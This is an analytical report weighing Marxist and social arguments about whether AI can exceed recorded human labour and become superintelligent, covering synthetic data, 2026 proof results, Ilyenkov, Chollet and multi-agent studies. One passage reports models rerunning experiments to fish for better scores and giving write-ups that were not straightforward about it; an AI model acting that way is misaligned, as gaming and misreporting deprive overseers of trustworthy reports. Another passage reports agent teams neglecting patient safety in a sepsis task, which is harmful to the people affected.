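|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, then its own | People chose Go | The rules of Go |
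| AlphaGo Zero | Its own games | People chose Go | The rules of Go |
| Language model trained by reward | Human text, then its own attempts | Mostly people | An answer key or a program |
| Absolute Zero | Human text, then its own attempts | The model, within three set kinds | A program that runs code |

All four also run on hardware that people built, with learning algorithms that people designed.

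A language model never gives any word a probability of exactly zero, so every possible text is in one sense already "in" the model, including proofs that no one has found. In this sense, rewards can only draw out what the model already contained after learning from human text. But a model with random parameters that has not been trained on any human writing also contains every possible text in this sense, so being "already in the model" can't be what limits a model trained with rewards.

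Learning from human text lets a model succeed often enough for further training to reward its successes. A random model would practically never write a working program, so an algorithm that learns from successes would have nothing to learn from. A model trained on a lot of code sometimes writes a program that works, and further training can build on that. How far the model improves from that starting point depends on the tasks, the checks and the amount of computation.

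Some Marxists noticed early on that companies want to depend less on recorded human behaviour. James Steinhoff applies labour process theory, the study of how employers organise and control work, to the AI industry. DigiLabour's interview with him, *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*, mentions his interest in software that automates the making of AI. In *The universality of the machine*, Steinhoff (2024) returns to Braverman's question of how capital absorbs workers' skills and knowledge.

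Steinhoff's work on synthetic data bears most directly on this limit. Synthetic data are generated by a program instead of recorded from the world. A glassworks that wants to detect cracked bottles could photograph thousands of them and pay people to mark the cracks. Or it could have a graphics program draw bottles with cracks in known places, so that nobody has to mark them. In *Toward a political economy of synthetic data*, Steinhoff argues that the appeal of such data goes beyond avoiding objections to surveillance. In his view, "severing data from human subjectivity" helps capital to automate the production of automation. This fits what he sees as capital's general tendency to free its circuit from dependence on anything outside it.

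Starting from Marx, Steinhoff therefore reaches a very different prediction from the data route's. If firms profit from making models less dependent on human records, they will keep trying to do so. Whether they can is a technical question. Repeatedly training a model on its own unchecked output can make it worse, a problem called model collapse, but *Absolute Zero* checked its tasks before training on them.

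### The proofs of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day, and it passed.

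The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol that startled the commentators. The proof counts against the weaker ceiling, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. But it is a poor case for studying what a model inherits, because it is so hard to read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

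A result from October is much easier to analyse. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present an algorithm that Claude discovered and they then simplified and strengthened. The algorithm concerns two basic problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps.

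After decades of work, nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and they used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithm lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which matters because it disproves both assumptions. It has no practical value for now, because the improved exponent alone would save only about 1% of the running time for a million numbers, and the method's fixed overhead is enormous.

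Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about a large table. Imagine N people in one room and N in another, each with a list of which of D languages they speak. The table has a cell for every pair of people, one from each room, and the cell contains the number of languages they share. Suppose we want only some of the cells, N²/√D of them. Comparing those pairs one at a time takes D steps per pair, or N²√D altogether. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 fills in the whole table in slightly more than N² steps. Claude's algorithm gets the wanted cells in about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per cell of the table. (N has to be at least D¹⁸ for this, so even with four languages each room needs about 69 billion people.)

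Most of the parts were old. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two small tables of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight, and how to multiply large ones by applying the method repeatedly. Arnold Schönhage found an identity for computing two small products at once with ten multiplications, and Coppersmith built his algorithm on it. The conversions from 3SUM and shortest routes came from years of work in complexity theory, some of it by Vassilevska Williams herself.

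Methods like Coppersmith's repeatedly split a calculation into smaller ones until they reach a huge number of single multiplications. The new part of Claude's algorithm was to follow only the branches that the wanted cells need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Skipping branches saves little if the wanted cells together need nearly all of them. With Schönhage's identity they don't, because each cell needs one multiplication of its own and shares all its others with many cells.

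A later paper makes the sharing easier to see. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, which they wrote with the help of AI agents, use this identity:

Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

The sum runs over j = 1, 2, 3, with p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. The right-hand side is the number we want. For example, if the p's are 2 and 3 and the q's are 1 and 4, the answer is 2 + 12 = 14. If every x and y is 1, the three brackets are 5, 18 and −3. They add up to 20, and subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 14.

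This method uses seven multiplications for one cell instead of two. But the x's and y's cancel whatever their values, so we can choose them so that the six products in the brackets also help compute other cells. Only the subtracted product is specific to this cell. In a version where each shared product serves 81 cells, each cell takes an average of 1 + 6/81, or about 1.07, multiplications instead of two. If we don't need most of the cells, we can also skip the products that belong only to them.

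Claude inherited the identity, the recursive method and the conversions, and found a way to combine them that settled two old questions. Two specialists who knew these ideas had looked for something similar and missed it. If "exceeding recorded human work" means producing a result that no record contains and that experts had failed to find, Claude exceeded it. A defender of the data route could count only results that use no inherited ideas, but by that standard Alman and Vassilevska Williams have never exceeded recorded work either, and neither did Coppersmith, who started from Schönhage.

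We don't know how much of Claude's ability here came from imitating mathematical writing and how much from training by reward. This makes no difference to the ceiling, because the premise covered everything that comes from recorded work, whether through imitation or reward.

### A training method the models could not rediscover

Proofs are an unusually favourable case because a computer can check whether they are correct. Machine learning research is messier. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen and Lynette Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way of training language models. The test compared their work with a recent method, developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised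 chips and no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for slower training. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and neither model's write-up was straightforward about the reruns.

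Claude failed to develop a training method that a human team had developed. This is the best recent evidence for the view that models mostly rearrange what they have read, since a model that could invent whatever it liked should have been able to develop it too. The result also counts against Land's view that superintelligence is easy.

But the follow-up tests suggest that the data was not the cause. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read the human paper during training and showed signs of remembering it. Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after some bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the models matched the original. If the missing record had been the only obstacle, supplying it should have been enough. At least part of what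 the models lacked was the ability to carry out a long and noisy experimental project, which better training might improve.

It was also a single task, and Owen and Bye themselves say that recent models do far better on it than models would have a year earlier. A failure in October 2026 shows only what those models could not do with that budget, while the exclusion claim needs a reason why no later model could succeed.

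### Who made the proof checker?

Rather than deny these results, a Marxist would do better to argue that rewards and proof checkers are products of labour too. People built Lean, and a large community of volunteers built Mathlib, the library of checked mathematics that Claude relied on to verify the 3SUM result. Programmers wrote the software that runs the code in *Absolute Zero*. People invented Go, and others decided that AlphaGo Zero should win at it. A machine that seems to learn by itself is learning inside an arrangement that a great many people made, many of them unpaid.

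All of this is true, and it is a good correction to Land. It defends the thesis that AI originates in social labour, even for systems that never see a human example. But it does not show that a model is limited by the work it learned from, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those two factors from 8,633 alone takes longer, and the difference becomes vast for numbers of several hundred digits. The people who wrote Lean could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but their rules for recognising a valid step work equally well on a proof that none of them could produce. Likewise, the inventors of Go didn't need to be good at the game to define what counts as winning.

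The labour in a checker affects what a model can learn, since a faulty checker will reward the wrong things, and in some fields people can't write a checker at all. Superintelligence would have to cover strategy and persuasion as well as mathematics, and no program can check today whether a peace treaty will hold for thirty years. Human judgement can fill some of the gap, because people can often recognise a better plan than they could have made themselves. Some results also show up quickly in sales or votes. Where neither is available, models may well improve much more slowly. But this is because those fields lack quick and reliable feedback, which human diplomats lack too.

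## Whether intelligence is social by nature

Someone who accepts that a model can go beyond the work it learned from may still deny that it is intelligent, let alone superintelligent, by arguing that intelligence is social and a single machine is not a society.

Pasquinelli comes close to this argument. At the end of his book he calls any technological apparatus, AI included, "a crystallization of a productive social process". In an earlier essay, *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning* (2016), he called machine intelligence "sociomorphic" and wrote that it mirrors social intelligence in order to control it. He also told Anderson that AI "has nothing to do with human intelligence" and that a machine does not learn as a child does. Together these remarks suggest that machines only reflect an intelligence that belongs to society. But they are mostly about where machines get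 their form, and the argument needs a claim about what intelligence is.

### From others, with others, or only as a group

The mildest claim, which this report calls the acquisition thesis, is that people acquire their intelligence from other people. Its best-known defender is the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In the 2016 essay, Pasquinelli cites Vygotsky's view that we form an image of our own mind only after picturing the minds of the adults around us.

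Chukhrov (2020), in *The Philosophical Disability of Reason*, retells the case of Alexander Suvorov, a deaf-blind pupil at a special school in Zagorsk, near Moscow. Suvorov later studied at Moscow University and earned a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing, he replied that he did see and hear, "by the eyes of all our friends, all people, all humankind".

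The acquisition thesis is very plausible, but it gives no reason to exclude machines, since a model also gets most of its abilities from what people have said and done. Levant asks whether human intelligence, like AI's, might come from social practices and not from the individual brain. If it does, Pasquinelli's contrast between the child and the machine becomes weaker, because both learn from society, though in very different ways.

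The exercise thesis is the stronger claim that people can use their intelligence only together with others. This is true of conversation, but Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in near-secrecy for about seven years. He relied on other mathematicians' theorems throughout, and his former student Richard Taylor helped him close a gap that a colleague found in the proof in 1993. Still, nobody would say that Wiles lacked intelligence while he worked alone.

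In the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, Marx calls production by an isolated individual outside society as absurd as a language without people who talk to each other. But he allows a rare exception for a civilised person cast away in the wilderness, in whom the social forces are "already dynamically present". A trained model on a computer with no network connection is in a similar position.

The social route needs a third claim, the collective thesis, that only the group is intelligent and a person is at most one of its parts. INTLEKT's *Artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023) states this thesis plainly, calling intelligence "collective by nature". But the same essay treats what looks like a single intelligent being as an ecosystem of cells, neurons and cognitive modules. If a brain counts as a collective because it has many interacting parts, so does a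 neural network. If it doesn't, the thesis implies that Wiles was not intelligent either, so it doesn't distinguish him from the machine.

Even if the collective thesis is true, the argument still has to show that machines can't form an intelligent collective, among themselves or with people.

### Ilyenkov's machine civilisation

The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov tried to show something like this in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, when cybernetics was fashionable there and some of its supporters expected it to explain the mind. His main text on the subject is a 1966 essay he wrote with the psychologists Alexander Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov. Spivakov quotes it at length, in Russian, in *Thinking Mould Spread Out on the Stones of Distant Planets* (2021).

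The essay starts from the idea that thinking does not happen inside the skull, because a person thinks with a language, tools, books and other people that existed before that person was born. Ilyenkov and his co-authors call thinking an individually exercised function of the "body of civilisation" that all people share. It follows, they say, that a perfect artificial copy of one brain, like a natural brain in isolation, would think no more than a telegraph pole or mould on the rocks of a distant planet.

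They then consider two ways to build a thinking machine. One is to give machines a civilisation of their own. To put a mind equal to ours into a single machine, they write, would mean creating "a whole machine civilisation, competing with our human one". The other is to build a machine that joins human civilisation, which would need every organ that people use to take in their culture. They count the organs of sexual love among these, and point out that people who have them can already produce thinking beings without engineers.

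Ilyenkov made fun of the first option in a 1968 story, *The Mystery of the Black Box*. As Chukhrov tells it, one of the machines, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on Earth. Its program requires it to keep improving, but outer space has no sounds for it to hear. Contradictions like this make the machines break down, so they submit to a Black Box, which neutralises every contradiction. In Spivakov's account, the box is empty, and the machines vote to become like it.

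The joke depends on Ilyenkov's view that thinking means rebuilding one's whole way of thinking to deal with a contradiction. That was a reasonable complaint about programs made of fixed rules, which a contradiction can halt. It applies less well to a network trained on the writing of millions of people who often contradict each other.

More importantly, the essay sets conditions for a thinking machine without proving that nobody could meet them. Building a machine civilisation would be an enormous project, but that doesn't make it impossible. Ilyenkov presents a machine civilisation in competition with ours as absurd, but this is roughly the outcome that people who fear superintelligence are warning about.

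Ilyenkov's favourite example counts against the claim that joining human civilisation requires every organ. He gave theoretical support to the Zagorsk school, where Suvorov entered human culture largely through touch. Suvorov did have a body and teachers who worked with him by hand, and a language model has had neither. A follower of Ilyenkov could therefore say that the model only processed the records of our culture and never joined it. Even if so, processing the records was enough for Claude to find an algorithm that two specialists had looked for and missed. If joining a culture means something more than this, a machine may be able to outperform people without joining one.

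Ilyenkov did believe in one superhuman machine, capitalism. The 1966 essay describes it as a vast machine made of millions of smaller ones, which has escaped human control and become "smarter and more powerful" than any individual. He therefore accepted that a system could outthink people and rule them, but insisted that it would be a social system. This position is much closer to the redescription claim than to the exclusion claim.

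### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the intelligence outside our heads

People with no interest in Marx have made similar arguments. In November 2017 François Chollet, a Google engineer known for the machine-learning library Keras, published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which would design a better one still.

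Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of what makes a person capable. A newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long. He thought most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in our civilisation. None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own, so he saw no reason to expect a single AI to do so. He added that science advances at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists multiplies, because each advance makes the next one harder.

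This resembles Ilyenkov's argument, but Chollet drew a narrower conclusion. He accepted that civilisation as a whole might one day build superhuman AI, and denied only that such an AI would then set off a runaway process by itself. His essay is about how fast AI could improve and who would improve it, so someone could agree with all of it and still expect superintelligence.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied a few days later. He granted that no mind is completely general and that every mind needs an environment to learn from, but argued that humans are far more general than chimpanzees and that the difference in their brains is a large part of the reason. (In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, in their home alongside their baby son for nine months. She picked up a good deal but never learned to speak.) Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo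 Zero, which had just surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go.

Yudkowsky's argument about society is more convincing than Chollet's. If most intelligence lies in civilisation, then a system's abilities depend heavily on how well it draws on civilisation, and an AI can draw on ours. It can read far more of our books than any person could. Chollet's argument from billions of brains is also weaker than it sounds, because those brains all had much the same design and a short life, and nobody could copy the best ones. But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen. Progress in Go doesn't require building laboratories or waiting for slow experiments, so the bottlenecks Chollet described hardly arise there.

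Chollet's position has since moved. He changed "impossibility" in the title to "implausibility". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. He also published ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test for it. One machine can have more of this efficiency than another, which fits poorly with the idea that intelligence lies mostly in civilisation. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the puzzles in December 2024, Chollet, a long-standing sceptic about language models, called it a genuine breakthrough. The following month he and Mike Knoop announced a company, Ndea, to build general AI. All this is consistent with doubting that there will be an intelligence explosion, but it makes his views weak support for the claim that a machine can't be intelligent.

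### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models belong alongside writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. They consider it a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents.

These technologies work by simplifying. A market reduces what millions of people know and want to a price, as Hayek stressed, and a bureaucracy reduces a complicated life to the entries on a form. A large model similarly condenses a huge body of text and images. Each simplification loses something and benefits some people more than others, so the four researchers would like social scientists to study large models as they have studied markets and states. They think talk of coming superintelligent agents distracts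 from this work.

This is a good account of what a model is, and it agrees with much of Pasquinelli's view without depending on his history. It is less informative about agents. People now routinely give AI agents a goal in the morning and find the work done by evening, which nobody can do with a writing system. The comparison with bureaucracies even shows that something can be both a social technology and an agent. A tax office is clearly a social technology, and it also pursues people for years, across borders, without the finance minister directing each step.

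### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model and asks them to find the security flaws in a very large program. One copy splits the program into parts and hands them out, most of the others read a part each, a few check the reports, and one keeps a shared list. All the copies have the same parameters, but each soon has different information because it has read different code.

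The copies resemble a society in that they divide their work, keep records and correct each other. They differ greatly from any human society because they have no childhoods, property or food. But anyone who thinks this difference matters has to explain why finding the flaws would require any of these things.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a system a collective superintelligence if it consists of many smaller intellects and vastly outperforms every existing system across many general fields. None of the members has to be exceptional. He illustrates this with "MegaEarth", a planet with our technology and level of organisation but a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such geniuses would be alive on MegaEarth at once. If Bostrom's concept makes sense, superintelligence could still be possible even if the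 collective thesis is true.

Bostrom says that such a collective does best on problems that its members can easily split up. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the limit on how much faster they can work. If a share s of a job can't be split, n workers finish it at most 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one worker. If 5% of the job can't be split, a thousand copies finish it at most about 20 times as fast as one.

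The copies may also be too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each choose between two services, A and B. Together they can complete eight jobs, but only if at least six of them choose A and at least two choose B. If all nine choose A, they complete six jobs, and if all nine choose B, two. If each chooses independently at random with the best possible odds, they complete 7.4 on average. But if they all follow the same random number, they all choose the same service, and with odds of 70% for A they would average 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

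In some conditions the experimenters gave all nine agents the same random number, and in others they gave each agent its own. For two models, Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the groups' results differed markedly.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a related problem with traffic. Agents that received the same congestion warning tended to react the same way, although they never communicated, and this left the group much worse off. In mixed groups with a large share of agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

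A human society avoids some of these problems because its members differ in what they know and want. But copies of a model don't need different personalities to avoid crowding the same road, because whoever runs them can give them different roles, different information or just different random numbers.

### Who takes responsibility in a team of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders. The members of each team were copies of a single model and shared a goal. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to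 $1,000 or less.

The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating exactly the right 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points.

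Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for each person in a group leaving a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about four points. This is good evidence, but it relies on another Claude model's labels of the behaviour in transcripts, and the explanation worked less well for the news task.

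Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably helped. The best remedy resembled the way people have long run hospitals and building sites. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became responsible for safety, with the power to change any file.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a different arrangement, in which every agent works for a different person and all of them need the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone:

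| Setting | What the users share | Coordinator | Team that can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Software release | Machines for testing code | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | A full calendar | 85% of urgent cases handled | 70% |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | Kept a user's special request about twice as often as the team | |

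The percentages above are for Claude Opus 5. In the research setting, agents also participated less as teams grew. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything at all fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the personal assistant setting, almost every special request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving the message.

The remedies differed by setting. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the team's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. For the personal assistants, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed team episodes but blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and about 73% then succeeded.

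In both studies, one agent that could see the whole problem usually did better than several that each saw a part. This is awkward for both the exercise thesis and the collective thesis, and neither study suggests that intelligence appears only in groups. But the studies don't show that groups of agents are generally less capable. A team that catches fewer sepsis cases also spends less money, so Srinivasan and colleagues measured the team's priorities more than its skill. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated firms of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned with what people wanted. They also mention that many agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

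### Exclusion or form

If the labour theory of automation is right, engineers should also be able to copy the way people coordinate their work, and a safety lead with power over every file looks like an early example. A defender of the social route can still insist that a thousand copies, however well organised, are not a society because only human beings can form one. But the argument then depends entirely on that premise, which nothing in the labour theory supports.

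The defender could instead define intelligence as requiring membership of human society. No machine would then be intelligent, just as no submarine swims if swimming requires limbs. But this definition would not rule out superintelligence as defined by performance. A system that outdid us in science, strategy and persuasion would be just as dangerous or useful if we called it something else.

The social thesis therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, but it suggests that one would draw heavily on human culture and might consist of many agents that divide tasks and share records. The evidence for the reliance on culture is strong, at least for general-purpose systems. The division into many agents is only a tendency, since AlphaZero succeeded as a single system and a coordinator working alone often outperformed the team. If superintelligence does take this form, testing one copy of a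 model will not be enough to predict how a thousand copies will behave together.

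## Whether dependence on human labour prevents autonomy

A machine could surpass people in every field and still break down soon after people stopped maintaining it. The upkeep route builds on this possibility, and its most developed version is in Pasquinelli's November 2025 lecture.

Pasquinelli observes that people keep finding new ways of working and living together. Machines that suited the old ways no longer fit, so engineers have to adapt them to capture the new ones. The machines never capture everything, partly because workers resist. AI models have the same problem because they learn from a record of society that ends on a certain date, so Pasquinelli thinks they will always need fresh data and calls automation "never autonomous".

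He is right that society keeps changing and that a model which knows only the tax rules of two years ago will give bad advice. But so will an accountant who has spent those two years on an Antarctic base. She can read up on the changes when she gets home, and an AI agent can look them up on the web without retraining. Nobody would say the accountant lacks autonomy because other people wrote the new rules.

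The argument also treats information about people as if it were work for the machine. A fox needs up-to-date information about rabbits, but the rabbits aren't working for it. A system that learned about new habits from prices, traffic cameras and its own dealings with customers would depend on people only in that it had to observe them to predict their behaviour, and this would give them no control over what it did.

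### The people who prepare the data

People also do a lot of work specifically for AI systems, much of it easy to overlook. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, compares this work to housework, which people long refused to count as work because women did it at home and supposedly for love. One of his examples is reCAPTCHA, a test in which web users pick out objects in pictures to prove they are human. Their answers also help train image recognition for Google and for Waymo's self-driving cars.

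Casilli, a sociologist, had earlier studied paid online work together with Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020). They found that people prepare data for AI, check what it produces, and sometimes secretly stand in for it. A worker might transcribe recordings to train a voice assistant, check whether the assistant understood a customer, or type out the customer's request because the assistant can't yet do it.

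Casilli's concept of digital labour is broad enough to cover both people who label pictures for a living and people who post holiday photographs. Both produce data, but they have different kinds of power over developers. Labellers can strike, which affects a developer who needs new labels, but people who posted text ten years ago can't take it back from companies that have already copied it. Much of the labour that models rely on is therefore already dead labour, which the people who did it can no longer withhold.

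The website gentic.news describes a two-tier labour market in which labellers in Nairobi earn $1.32 to $2 an hour and people with doctorates in San Francisco earn $40 to $100. The Nairobi figures seem to be old, since they match what the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 about Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, said its more than 30,000 contractors earned about $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. By those figures, the average contractor worked about 35 minutes a day.

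Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that 154 to 435 million people did gig work online, but this also includes designers, translators and programmers.

AI is taking over some of this work. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared ChatGPT with online workers at sorting tweets and news articles by topic and viewpoint. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent. Online workers also use such models themselves. That year Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the workers they had hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model to do it.

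| Work | Who has usually done it | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | Low-paid online workers | Much of the routine labelling |
| Rating answers | Contractors | Scores many answers against written rules |
| Writing tasks and answer keys | Specialists | Writes many of the tasks, less often the hardest |
| Looking after training runs | Engineers | Most of the routine monitoring |
| Building and repairing data centres, chip factories and power stations | Technicians, electricians, builders | Little of the physical work |

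The Babbage principle would lead us to expect roughly this. A developer who has divided the work into tasks can give the simple ones to a model and pay people only for the skills it still lacks. Total human work may even grow for a while, because developers want harder tasks as their models improve. But there are now fewer things that only people can do, and Pasquinelli gives no reason why that number should stop falling at any particular point.

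### Lohmann on living labour and scaling

Larry Lohmann, a researcher at the British organisation The Corner House, thinks there is such a point. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (2026), he treats AI as part of the conflict between living and dead labour, and names animate movement, rhythms and rules as key features of living labour. He also dismisses as false propaganda the claim that scaling (training ever larger models with more data and computing power) might lead to artificial general intelligence.

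In an earlier talk, *The World Ecology of Living Labour* (2023), Lohmann suggested that living labour is action in a "space of reasons", meaning that people can justify what they say and do. He thinks this ability takes a long time to evolve in a species and to develop in a person. In bianet's interview *Larry Lohmann*, he says that developers of general AI are trying to replicate billions of years of biological and social evolution by applying enough energy to computer processors. He calls this "hopeless, insane" and says it would gradually absorb all the available energy in the universe.

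This would be a serious problem if developers had to repeat evolution, but they train their models on the writing of people whom evolution has already produced. This shortcut is an odd omission from a theory that stresses how much machines take from society. Human-level thinking also doesn't inherently require much energy, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

A model can explain a step in its work and withdraw it when someone points out a mistake, but Lohmann could reply that it only imitates a person who answers for what they do. We can't punish a model in any ordinary sense, and the reasons it gives are sometimes not the ones that produced its answer. These limits may be a good reason not to let an AI system act as a judge, but they wouldn't stop it from making and carrying out a plan, which is all that operational autonomy requires.

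Lohmann may be right that scaling alone is not enough, but a limit on scaling doesn't imply a limit on every method. Developers have already added others, such as training by reward and running models in a loop as agents. Lohmann also argues that dead labour can never replace living labour because capital needs both, but this argument depends on Marx's theory of value.

### Model collapse

Pasquinelli's most specific evidence for permanent dependence on human labour is model collapse, in which models can get worse when trained on text generated by other models. He calls it "tangible analogy and evidence" for a crisis of automation. He argues that the web is filling with AI output, so developers need a constant supply of living labour to produce uncontaminated data.

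The lecture cites *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

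A bell curve shows how this can happen. Take 100 measurements, such as people's heights, and calculate their mean and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw 100 imaginary heights from a bell curve with that mean and variance, fit a new curve to them, and carry on. If vₖ is the variance of the curve in generation k and n is the number of measurements, the expected variance of the next curve is

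E[vₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n)vₖ

The variance shrinks because we measure each distance from the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. With 100 measurements, we expect to lose 1% of the variance per generation. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original, and the imaginary population has almost no very tall or very short people left.

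Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. But random errors still compound from one generation to the next, and in a typical run the variance falls to about 36%. Rare words are lost in the same way as rare heights. A word that occurs in one sentence in a thousand has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 sentences. If the word is absent, a model trained only on that sample can't learn it, and neither can the model's successors.

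Sample size matters a great deal. With a million measurements in each generation, 100 generations would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01%. Keeping the original data matters even more. If we fit each new curve to the original 100 heights as well as the 100 new ones, the expected variance settles within about 1% of the original sample's. Similarly, when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

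In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so that after 100 generations it is 100 times what it was after one. If the old data stay, the error grows in proportion to

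1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

where n is now the number of generations. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The researchers also trained small language models on children's stories and found the same pattern, with errors rising when they replaced the data and not when they added to it.

Synthetic data can still do damage even if the damage is limited. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But their result covers only synthetic data that nobody has selected or corrected. Developers can remove bad text, run generated programs to see whether they work, and keep using everything people wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

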